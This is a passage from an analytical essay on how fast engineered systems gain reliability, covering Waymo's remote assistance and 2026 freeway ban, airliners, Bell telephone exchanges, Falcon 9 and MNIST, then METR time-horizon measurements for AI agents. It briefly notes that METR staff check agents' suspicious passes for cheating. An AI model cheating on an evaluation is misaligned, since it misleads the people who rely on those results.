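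In the twelve years since Karpathy's ride, reliability was the main obstacle for roughly the first six, up to the Phoenix launch, and perhaps for three more while Waymo prepared for denser cities. After that, cost, permits and expansion seem to have mattered more. Karpathy would not say self-driving was achieved in 2020 or 2023, because he means a service so widespread that people no longer need a driving licence. But much of what remains to be done to reach that goal has little to do with adding nines of reliability.

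### Remote assistance

When a driverless Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, it can contact a remote assistant, who might confirm that the two left lanes are blocked. The car keeps driving itself, whereas a remote driver would steer and brake from a distance. Waymo says remote assistance helped it expand safely, and that an independent audit accepted its cars as autonomous.

Karpathy suspected that people were more involved than passengers realise. "We've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them," he told Patel, though he added that he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo's system.

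A Waymo car mostly fits the definition of an unsupervised agent, since nobody reviews its steering before it turns. But it can ask a human assistant for help, and this can add nines. For example, a car that meets a confusing scene every 100 miles and gets one in ten of them wrong on its own would fail once every 1,000 miles. If it asked for help in 99% of the cases it would have got wrong, and the assistant always answered correctly, it would fail once every 100,000 miles. It would gain two nines by recognising when it is confused, without driving any better. Waymo's crash rates measure the cars and their assistants together, so they don't show how many nines the cars would have alone.

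### The freeway pause of November 2026

Waymo's trouble on freeways began with construction zones. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and issued a recall, reporting more than a dozen cases in which its cars had entered closed construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It resumed the rides later in the year. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

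On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions and called the episodes largely isolated.

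The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, which covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. But it shows that you can learn little from a good average about situations that are rare in the data. The fault was still there after Waymo had identified it, issued a recall for it and gone back on the road. The DMV acted without waiting for an injury or weighing the incursions against millions of safe miles. It wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction.

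### What carries over to software agents

The physical danger of self-driving mostly doesn't carry over to AI agents. A driverless taxi company has to put a safety driver in every test car until serious failures are very rare, because a single one can kill somebody. The maker of a coding agent can sell it with one nine of reliability and let customers catch the mistakes. Agents can therefore be useful at much lower reliability than taxis, and earn money while they improve. Tesla similarly sells driver assistance that the owner has to supervise.

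Agents also have more time to react than cars do. At 60 miles an hour a car covers 88 feet every second, and it can't safely stop in a freeway lane to ask a question. An agent working on a spreadsheet can wait an hour for an answer. Asking for help should therefore work better for agents than for cars, provided the agents recognise when they need it.

Driving is a narrower task than the work agents do, so the comparison understates how hard it is to make agents reliable. Even within driving, Waymo coped fairly well with new cities but not with freeway construction zones. An agent that moves between invoices, contracts and databases will meet unfamiliar kinds of task far more often. People also give agents harder work as the agents improve, as Karpathy did when he asked for larger and larger pieces of code. An agent's failure rate in use could then stay flat while the agent gets better, much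 as Waymo's disengagement rate seems to have done.

AI agents are cheap to copy, which makes the later nines less expensive to reach. Zoox needed cars, safety drivers and over a million miles of driving in a year to find 20 disengagements. A software company can run a million trials on rented computers, but it still needs a way to tell which ones failed. Copies also share their faults, as the three cars on Route 101 did.

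Mistakes are easier to undo in some tasks than in others. If an agent ruins a file, a programmer can restore yesterday's version, and little more than some time is lost. But nobody can recall leaked Social Security numbers, and an agent taking actions that can't be undone is in much the same position as a self-driving car.

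## How quickly did other engineered systems add nines?

The self-driving records don't show whether later nines take more work than earlier ones. Reliability engineers have evidence on this from a longer period. In 1964 J. T. Duane examined test records for products whose engineers fixed faults as they found them. At each failure, he divided the hours of testing so far by the number of failures so far to get the mean time between failures. He plotted this against the hours of testing, using logarithmic scales for both, and the points fell roughly along a straight line.

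A straight line on such a chart means that one quantity rises as a power of the other:

mean time between failures ∝ T^α

Here T is the total testing, and α, the slope of the line, measures how fast reliability grows. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for α in industry. According to NIST, many other engineers found similar lines in their data over the next three decades.

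Larry Crow of the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity later turned the line into a statistical model, whose history is in ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*. In Crow's model, failures arrive at random, at a rate that falls as testing goes on. JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026), a guide to statistical software, gives the rate after t hours as

ρ(t) = λβt^(β−1)

where λ sets the scale and β equals 1 − α. The failure rate therefore falls in proportion to t^(−α), and a tenfold cut takes 10^(1/α) times as much total testing. The number of failures that engineers have seen by then also grows, by a factor of 10^((1−α)/α).

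| Slope α | Growth in total testing per nine | Growth in total failures seen per nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,150× | 215× |
| 0.5 | 100× | 10× |
| 0.6 | 46× | 4.6× |

Suppose a machine with a slope of 0.5 fails every 10 hours after 100 hours of testing. It will fail every 100 hours after 10,000 hours of testing, and every 1,000 hours after a million. Its engineers will have seen about 20 failures by the first point, 200 by the second and 2,000 by the third.

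This is much worse than Karpathy's march of nines, in which every nine takes the same amount of work. If work means failures to investigate, constant work per nine requires a slope of 1, well above the typical range. If work means hours of testing, the failure rate would have to fall exponentially with testing, which no power law does. Constant work per nine is therefore an optimistic assumption for a product that improves only through testing and fixing, and it is not a general law of engineering.

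Dwyer calls Duane's line the ideal case, in which engineers correct each failure when they discover it, and says field data seldom look like that. No theory predicts the slope in advance, according to ReliaWiki's *Duane Model*, so a team learns its own slope only by testing. A redesign between phases of testing can also put the product on a new line, and ReliaSoft recommends Crow's model for tracking progress within a phase, not across phases.

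### Why rare faults are expensive

A 1984 study of IBM software by Edward Adams helps explain the rising cost. Adams treated each fault as causing random failures at its own average rate, and the rates differed enormously. About a third of the faults were so rare that a single customer would encounter each one about once in 5,000 years of use. Most of the benefit came from fixing a small number of frequent faults, which turned up early in a product's life.

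A made-up program shows how this produces Duane's line. It has one fault that causes a failure every 10 days, ten faults that each cause one every 1,000 days, and a hundred that each cause one every 100,000 days. At first it fails about once every nine days, almost always because of the first fault. Fixing that fault gains a nine. The next nine takes ten fixes, and the one after that takes a hundred. A fault that causes a failure every 1,000 days also takes about 1,000 days of running to find, so each group takes a hundred times as much testing to find as the group before. A tenfold drop in the failure rate for each hundredfold increase in testing is a slope of 0.5.

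Fixes can also introduce new faults. Adams concluded that once code had accumulated hundreds of months of use, a typical customer was better off waiting for most of the remaining faults to cause trouble than installing fixes for them in advance.

The example assumes that every fault needs its own fix, so a change that removes fifty rare faults together would break the pattern. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) notes that engineers can also count design improvements made before any physical testing as reliability growth, which is useful for systems such as satellites that they can't test in operation.

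### Airliners

Arnold Barnett of MIT measures air safety by a passenger's chance of dying on a given flight. According to MIT News, that chance fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, dropping by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9 from each period to the next. Barnett compares this to Moore's law, with the risk halving every decade.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) finds that the accident rate fell dramatically in the first decade of the jet age and has fallen more slowly since. For US jets, *Airline Safety* puts the risk of death per flight in 1977–86 at a tenth of its level in the early 1960s.

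Duane's formula allows a rough comparison with test programmes. In the formula, the current failure rate is 1 − α times the average rate since the start. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures since 1959, or 0.65 per million. Over the last ten years the rate has been about 0.1 per million, judging by Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). That gives a slope of about 0.85, so each nine took about 15 times as much flying in total. (Applying the formula across sixty years and many kinds of aircraft stretches it a long way, and the two manufacturers count slightly different things.)

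Redesign probably explains much of the difference. Airbus divides jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average of fatal accidents for each:

| Generation | In service from | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Early jets | 1952 | 2.45 |
| Better autopilots | 1964 | 1.11 |
| Electronic displays and navigation | 1980 | 0.14 |
| Fly-by-wire | 1988 | 0.04 |

Third-generation aircraft have screens that show pilots where they are and systems that warn them of high ground. Their rate of fatal crashes into terrain while under control was 87% lower than the second generation's. In the fourth generation, computers keep the aircraft within safe limits whatever the pilot does with the controls, and accidents from loss of control fell by 91%. Each redesign added about one nine of reliability against one class of accident.

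Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Newer aircraft also flew in later decades, with better-trained crews. The comparison between the last two generations is fairer because both figures cover the same ten years. Even so, airlines may use their older aircraft differently, for example to carry cargo.

Airlines replace aircraft slowly, so these jumps are spread over decades and account for part of the smooth progress in the worldwide figures. Fly-by-wire jets entered service in 1988, and 37 years later they made only 59% of flights.

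Better operation mattered as well. In the 1980s airlines adopted training that teaches crews to work together and question one another's decisions, and later they added formal systems for managing risk. Safety still differs enormously between operators. Barnett found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the group of countries with the worst records as in the group with the best, a gap about as large as half a century of worldwide progress. A new airline can buy a safe aircraft, but it doesn't acquire the experience of the airlines that already fly it. According to *Airline Safety*, US airlines that started up after deregulation had, as a group, twelve times the death risk of the established ones in 1979–86.

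Accidents and fatal accidents fell at different speeds. Between the last two decades, Boeing's rate for all accidents fell by 35% and its rate for fatal ones by 60%. Since 1959, 29% of the accidents it counts have killed someone, but in the last ten years only 10% have. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one accident per 800,000 flights in 2021–25 and one fatal accident per 5.6 million. Part of the gain in safety therefore seems to have come from making accidents less deadly rather than rarer. (Boeing and Airbus both leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not established its cause.)

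### Telephone exchanges

Telephone exchanges resemble AI agents more than aircraft do, because they run on software and their makers can update them in place. The Bell System, which ran most American telephones, put its first large computer-controlled exchange, the No. 1 ESS, into service in 1965. Bell designed these exchanges to be down no more than a few minutes a year, which is about five nines.

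Electronic telephone switches were less reliable at first. *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (Toy, 1978) attributes many early outages to hardware and software faults that "could only be weeded out with field experience", and to maintenance staff who were new to the machines. Engineers corrected most of the faults in the first few years but were still improving the system more than a decade after its launch.

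Bell had also built in duplicate equipment, so that a spare processor took over when the working one failed. Toy gives the mean time to failure of such a pair as

μ/(2λ²)

where λ is the failure rate of one processor and μ the rate at which technicians complete repairs. If a processor fails every 1,000 hours and takes two hours to repair, the pair fails every 250,000 hours, or about 28 years. The second processor adds 2.4 nines without anyone finding a single fault.

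Real exchanges gained less, because the formula covers only independent hardware failures. Hardware accounted for 20% of the downtime that processors caused, and software for 15%. Another 35% came from failures to detect or work around a fault, and 30% from human error, such as a technician pulling a circuit board out of the working processor while repairing the spare.

The first of Bell's No. 4 ESS long-distance exchanges opened in Chicago in January 1976. By early 1980, the average exchange had 1.4 service-affecting incidents a month, according to The Bell System Technical Journal (1981). The journal's chart of earlier years only goes up to eight a month, so the rate fell at most sixfold, or about three-quarters of a nine, in four years.

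Bell released a major new version of the software roughly once a year during that time. Engineers fixed 249 problems in the July 1976 version and 434 in the April 1978 version, even as incidents became rarer. Duane's formula predicts that each successive gain in reliability will take more fixes. But the program and the variety of exchanges it ran on were also growing, and either change would have exposed more faults.

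Bell's engineers didn't think it technically or economically feasible to find and fix every problem in so large a program, so they designed the exchange to keep working despite them. The mildest recovery lasted 1 to 15 seconds and lost only the calls on one failed piece of equipment. The most drastic reloaded the whole program, which took up to 20 minutes and disconnected everyone. Staff also did much of the risky work between midnight and 8 a.m., when few people were calling. As a result, exchanges that had more than one incident a month cut off only 0.18 calls in every 10,000. Counting incidents would therefore have given a very different number of nines from counting lost calls.

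In *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network*, Kuhn (1997) calculated from outage reports that by 1992–94 the US telephone network as a whole was available more than 99.999% of the time. About half the software in a telephone switch was for detecting and correcting errors. Calls could go around a failed switch, and support staff could correct its software from thousands of miles away. Software errors caused 14% of the large outages but only 2% of the lost customer time, partly because restarting a switch often got it working again.

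The network's progress was uneven. In 1990 AT&T's long-distance service failed across the country when its systems were exchanging messages meant to help the network cope with one failed switch. GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, found more than 1,000 outages in 1990 and 1991 that each affected at least 10,000 customers for 15 minutes or longer.

### A rocket and a digit reader

SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket improved in jumps. The company lost one in flight in June 2015 and another on the launch pad in September 2016, two failures in the rocket's first 29 missions. Falcon 9 then flew more than 300 times before its next failure, in July 2024. That is a gain of about 1.3 nines, but the estimate is loose because it is based on only three failures.

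After the first loss, SpaceX replaced the struts that held helium bottles inside the upper stage, because a strut had broken. After the second, it changed how it loaded helium, and it later redesigned the bottles. The 2024 failure came from a cracked sensor line. SpaceX removed the line and was flying again in about two weeks. Frequent launches helped, as did inspecting recovered boosters, which makers of expendable rockets can't do.

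Machine learning has a long record on one fixed test of handwritten-digit recognition, MNIST, which has 10,000 test images. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that a simple linear classifier misread 12% of them, while their best neural networks misread about 0.7%, a gain of 1.2 nines from changing the method. By 2012, 14 years later, the best published error rate was 0.23%, a further gain of only half a nine.

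Progress slowed partly because many researchers had moved on to harder images. Scores also couldn't rise much further. About 15 of the 10,000 images have the wrong label, so a program that read every digit correctly would score 99.85%, or 2.8 nines.

### What made nines quick or slow

Taking the middle of each period as its date gives these rates:

| System and type of failure | Period | Nines gained | Years per nine |
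|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines worldwide, deaths per boarding | 1968–77 to 2018–22 | 1.6 | 30 |
| US jets, deaths per flight | Early 1960s to 1977–86 | 1.0 | About 20 |
| No. 4 ESS, incidents per exchange | 1976 to 1980 | At most 0.8 | At least 5 |
| Falcon 9, failed missions | 2010–16 to 2017–24 | 1.3 | 5 to 6 |
| MNIST, misread digits | 1998 to 2012 | 0.5 | 29 |

Karpathy remembers Tesla adding two or three nines in five years, which looks fast compared with these rates. The comparison is a little unfair to the airlines, because they already had more than five nines by Barnett's measure in 1968–77, while Tesla was working on its first few.

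The exchanges and the rocket improved faster than aviation as a whole, and both had short cycles of use and repair. Bell could send an urgent fix to every exchange at once and planned to install each new version everywhere within a year, while an airline that wanted fly-by-wire had to buy a new aircraft.

Running many identical machines also makes rare faults easier to find. A fault that appears once in 1,000 days takes about three years to show up on one machine, but about a day to show up among a thousand machines. If the maker then fixes the fault in all of them, every user benefits from a failure that only one user experienced.

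AI agents have this advantage to an unusual degree, because a developer can copy and update them so easily. If the amount of testing grew 4.6-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates the capacity to run agents is growing, total testing would grow a hundredfold in about three years, enough to add one nine at a slope of 0.5. With a slope of 0.3, a nine would take five years. Even under Duane's demanding formula, nines could arrive at a steady pace as long as testing kept growing exponentially, but would slow down sharply once that growth stopped.

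That calculation assumes that the developer can recognise the failures. An exchange that stops connecting calls is easy to notice, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier may leave a record that looks normal. The calculation also assumes that somebody fixes what the tests find, and at a slope of 0.5 each additional nine means ten times as many failures to fix. Finally, it assumes that the tests resemble real use. Bell found faults in the field that its laboratories had missed, because no two exchanges had quite the same equipment, and an AI agent's customers differ from one another far more than telephone exchanges did.

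Fixing an agent is also less straightforward than replacing a strut. A developer can correct a bug in the ordinary software around the model, such as a tool that returns the wrong date, much as Bell's engineers would have. But a mistake in the model's judgment has no single faulty line to rewrite, so the developer may have to change the instructions or retrain the model. Either can alter behaviour on tasks the agent used to do well, so Adams's warning about fixes that introduce new faults applies more strongly here.

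In exchange, retraining can remove many rare faults together, including odd ones like Patel's person waving at traffic. The gain would resemble those from terrain warnings, which removed most of one class of air crash, and from neural networks, which gained more than a nine on MNIST. Aviation has had four generations of jet since 1952, while AI companies release new models several times a year. Duane's line describes the patching between redesigns, so it may not apply well to a technology that its makers redesign so often.

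## How fast are AI agents adding nines?

METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to late 2026, so they span many of the redesigns that Duane's line leaves out. A time horizon is a length of task, and converting its growth into nines depends on how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. That rate of decline is much less certain than the growth in time horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

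The suite that METR used until late 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to training a classifier, and the longest would take a person about 30 hours. To measure how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can and uses the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

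Each agent gets the same instructions as the people did and tries every task several times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR's staff check suspicious passes for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results. Its formula, which METR explains in a research note of March 2026, can be rearranged to give the chance of success at a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

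When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives

T_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, the term in brackets is 1/4, so an agent with a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. A smaller slope makes the 80% horizon even shorter. The same formula gives a 99% horizon, but this requires extending the curve well past the region where METR has good data.

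A 50% success rate at a given task length can be an average over tasks the agent always completes, tasks it always fails, and tasks it sometimes completes. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The horizons so far

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
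|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high.

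The intervals widen towards the bottom because the suite has few hard tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above that length are unreliable. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In January Cotra had guessed that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that guess felt much too conservative.

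METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks. On it, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information. The models still fell short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgment.

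Growth in the 50% horizon has sped up. METR's original study of March 2025 found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Time Horizon 1.1 gives the same doubling time for the whole period, but 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for models since 2024. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months in the November measurements.

Some of that acceleration came from switching to a new task suite. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the measured horizon of one GPT-4 version by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the trend even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

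The doubling time is still more reliable than the horizons themselves. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the timings could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they double. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the true growth is faster than the measured growth.

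### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from horizons to nines. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is the constant hazard rate behind the compounding formula for long tasks, and it makes success decay as a radioactive isotope does:

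p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The horizon for any other success rate is

T_p = h × ln(p)/ln(½)

which makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, the 99% horizon a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. Each further nine divides it by ten.

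Under the formula, the failure rate is proportional to t/h when failures are rare. Adding a nine means cutting failures tenfold, so for tasks of a fixed length the agent needs a horizon ten times as long, which takes log₂(10), or 3.3, doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, adding a nine takes 23 months, which Ord rounds to two years. It takes 14 months if the doubling time is 4.3 months, and a year if it is 3.6 months.

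Under the half-life model, agents thus add nines at a steady pace, but the work per nine increases, whereas Karpathy claimed it stays constant. If effort grows 2.5-fold a year, like the computing capacity that Epoch AI tracks, it roughly triples in the 14 months between nines, so each nine takes about three times as much work as the last.

Ord argued for the model mostly because it is simple. He drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, even though his have one adjustable number and METR's have two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, while METR had measured it at a quarter. Ord offered the model as a starting assumption and asked for a proper statistical test.

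### A hazard rate that falls

Gus Hamilton supplied one in January 2026. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose risk of failure changes with age:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If the shape parameter k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's half-life model. The hazard rises during a task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. When it falls, an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next stretch. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model he tested. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people.

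This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. He changed his mind because the new curve's extra adjustable number came out below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

The revised model predicts fewer failures on long tasks and more on short ones. For an agent with a 12-hour half-life, the constant-hazard model predicts a 1% failure rate on ten-minute tasks. With k at 0.7, the predicted rate is 3.4%, because making a task ten times shorter now cuts the failure rate only fivefold. For the same reason, adding a nine at a fixed task length requires the horizon to grow by a factor of 10^(1/k), which is 27 when k is 0.7. That takes 4.7 doublings, compared with 3.3 in Ord's first model.

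METR records whether an attempt passed, not when a failed attempt went wrong, so its curves can't show whether an agent grows steadier as it works. The hazard rate is inferred by comparing short tasks with different, longer ones. Ord noticed in 2025 that a group of people who each had a constant hazard rate would, taken together, appear to have a falling one, because the weaker members fail early and the stronger ones remain. The same holds for a mixture of tasks. If some tasks defeat an agent whatever their length and others hardly ever do, the fitted k will be below 1 even if the agent's chance of a slip never changes during any single task.

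METR's data look like such a mixture. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task would be all passes or all failures if the attempts were independent and a simple curve gave the right chance of success for each task length. The actual share was 83%. So a falling hazard in METR's data is consistent with the decline in step accuracy that *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* measured during long runs.

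A mixture also changes how developers can add a nine. Reducing a general tendency to make mistakes would help a little on every task. When failures are concentrated in particular kinds of task, the developer has to find those kinds and teach the model to handle them, which is closer to the fault-by-fault work that Adams described at IBM.

### One agent on three curves

The choice of curve makes little difference near 50% success but a very large one at 99%. The table applies all three formulas to an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon. The slope of 0.6 for METR's curve is calculated from METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which give horizons of 12 hours at 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%.

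| Curve | Success on one-hour tasks | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 94% | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Weibull, k = 0.7 | 89% | 1.7 minutes | 4 seconds |
| METR's logistic, β = 0.6 | 81% | 19 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The last figure is not credible because it comes from extrapolating a curve to tasks far shorter than any in the suite.

The time per nine varies less because it depends only on the slope. For the logistic curve, once failures are rare, cutting them tenfold takes 3.3/β doublings.

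| Curve | Doublings per nine | At 7 months per doubling | At 4.3 months | At 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.3 | 23 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.7 | 4.7 | 33 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| METR's logistic, β = 0.6 | 5.6 | 39 months | 24 months | 20 months |

Suppose a company wants 99% reliability on tasks that take a person an hour. Its agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours today, and that horizon doubles every 4.3 months. The company would wait 11 months on the constant-hazard curve, 22 months on the Weibull curve, and 32 months on METR's curve.

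METR's curve is the most pessimistic here only because of the slopes chosen. In the fits Ord compares, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. The March note also fits Opus 4.6's results on the same tasks in two other ways. The figures for its Weibull fit imply a shape of about 0.5 and a 99% horizon of about 8 seconds, shorter than METR's curve gives. Its logistic fit, which uses a single slope for all models, implies a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours and a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes.

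The data don't show clearly which curve is right. Hamilton compared his curve with METR's on 14 language models, and each fitted better on seven. METR tested about a dozen alternatives by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results. The single-slope logistic predicted best, with the Weibull and METR's standard curve close behind. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds its mechanism more plausible, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The single-slope curve has the most support so far, and it implies about four doublings per nine, or 17 months if horizons double every 4.3 months.

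### Failures on easy tasks

Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, according to the March note, and much of the disagreement comes from these few failures. METR's curve puts the probability of success on such tasks close to 1, so a handful of failures fits it badly, and accounting for them flattens the whole curve.

METR showed how large the effect is by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve dropped more steeply. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. By METR's formula, those two changes would lengthen the 99% horizon from 19 seconds to more than three and a half minutes.

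So an estimate of an agent's second nine depends largely on whether those easy failures are real. Some may come from badly written tasks or faults in the scoring program, in which case the agent is more reliable than the curve implies. But if an agent really fails one simple task in a hundred for reasons unrelated to length, a longer time horizon won't fix that. One of METR's alternative curves allows for such failures by capping success at 99.5%, on the grounds that people also fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Under that cap, an agent never exceeds 2.3 nines on any task, however short the task or long the agent's time horizon.

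Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI depends on its length, where METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to METR's line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their curves predicted held-out results better than the single-slope logistic on all 12 measures they used.

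The flat stretch makes 99% horizons hard to interpret. Several of the estimates above fall in it or near its lower edge, where a tiny change in an agent's success rate can move its horizon from 2 minutes to 30. A big jump in the 99% horizon might therefore reflect almost no gain in reliability. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. The trend in these scores almost matches METR's, which suggests that the flat stretch distorts individual horizons more than the overall pace.

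### Are the stricter horizons keeping up?

All of these times per nine assume that the curve keeps its shape while the horizon grows. METR expects it to, reasoning that horizons at higher success rates should follow similar trends because the 50% and 80% horizons have. In the original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Ord points out that if the horizons at all success rates grow by the same factor, the hazard rate must be falling by that factor at every point in a task. Hamilton's results are also consistent with a constant shape, since k changed little as models improved.

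The individual models of 2025 and 2026 fit the expectation less well.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | About 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |

The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 come from the older set of tasks. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) passed on the GPT-5 figures from METR's report. In the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold.

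These horizons are enough to estimate the time per nine without a forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 20% of 15-minute tasks, and METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives a failure rate of 9% at that length. The failure rate only about halved over a year in which the headline time horizon grew very fast. At that rate, adding a nine takes about three years.

That is probably too pessimistic. Noise in the human timings and the failures on easy tasks both push 80% horizons down and, for models near the top of the suite, push 50% horizons up. These effects would make the ratio grow as models approached the limit of the suite, even if the real curve kept its shape. METR also found that one slope for all models predicts best, which suggests that much of the apparent flattening is noise. With that common slope, and a 50% horizon of an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the failure rate on 15-minute tasks fell from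 24% to 5%, or a year and a half per nine.

One and a half to three years per nine is close to the 1.7 to 2.5 years that Karpathy's recollections of Tesla imply. But both estimates concern the early nines, and an agent that fails 5% of 15-minute tasks has only 1.3 nines. METR has not measured how long the third or fourth takes.

### The same models in real work

Each of METR's tasks comes with complete instructions and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded, and none requires knowing the project's history. METR says its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people graded the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

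OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how the company's researchers use coding agents and where the agents still perform unevenly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from that study and similar data from Google with an estimate of METR's 80% horizon. The estimate for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying 80% horizons in real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Comparing the same models reduces the gaps to 33-fold and 41-fold. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

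The comparison is imperfect because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from Epoch AI's capabilities index, not measured by METR. The times may also not be comparable, because METR times people who are new to the task and says that someone who already knew the project would be faster. If the companies' times refer to their own experienced staff, a 12-minute job there could take one of METR's contractors far longer.

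Naam also answers critics who say that some of the real tasks may be impossible for the agent, for example because it lacks access to something it needs. Even a small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of the tasks are impossible, regardless of length. To succeed at 80% overall, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest. With a slope of 0.6, it can do that only up to a task length one tenth of its ordinary 80% horizon.

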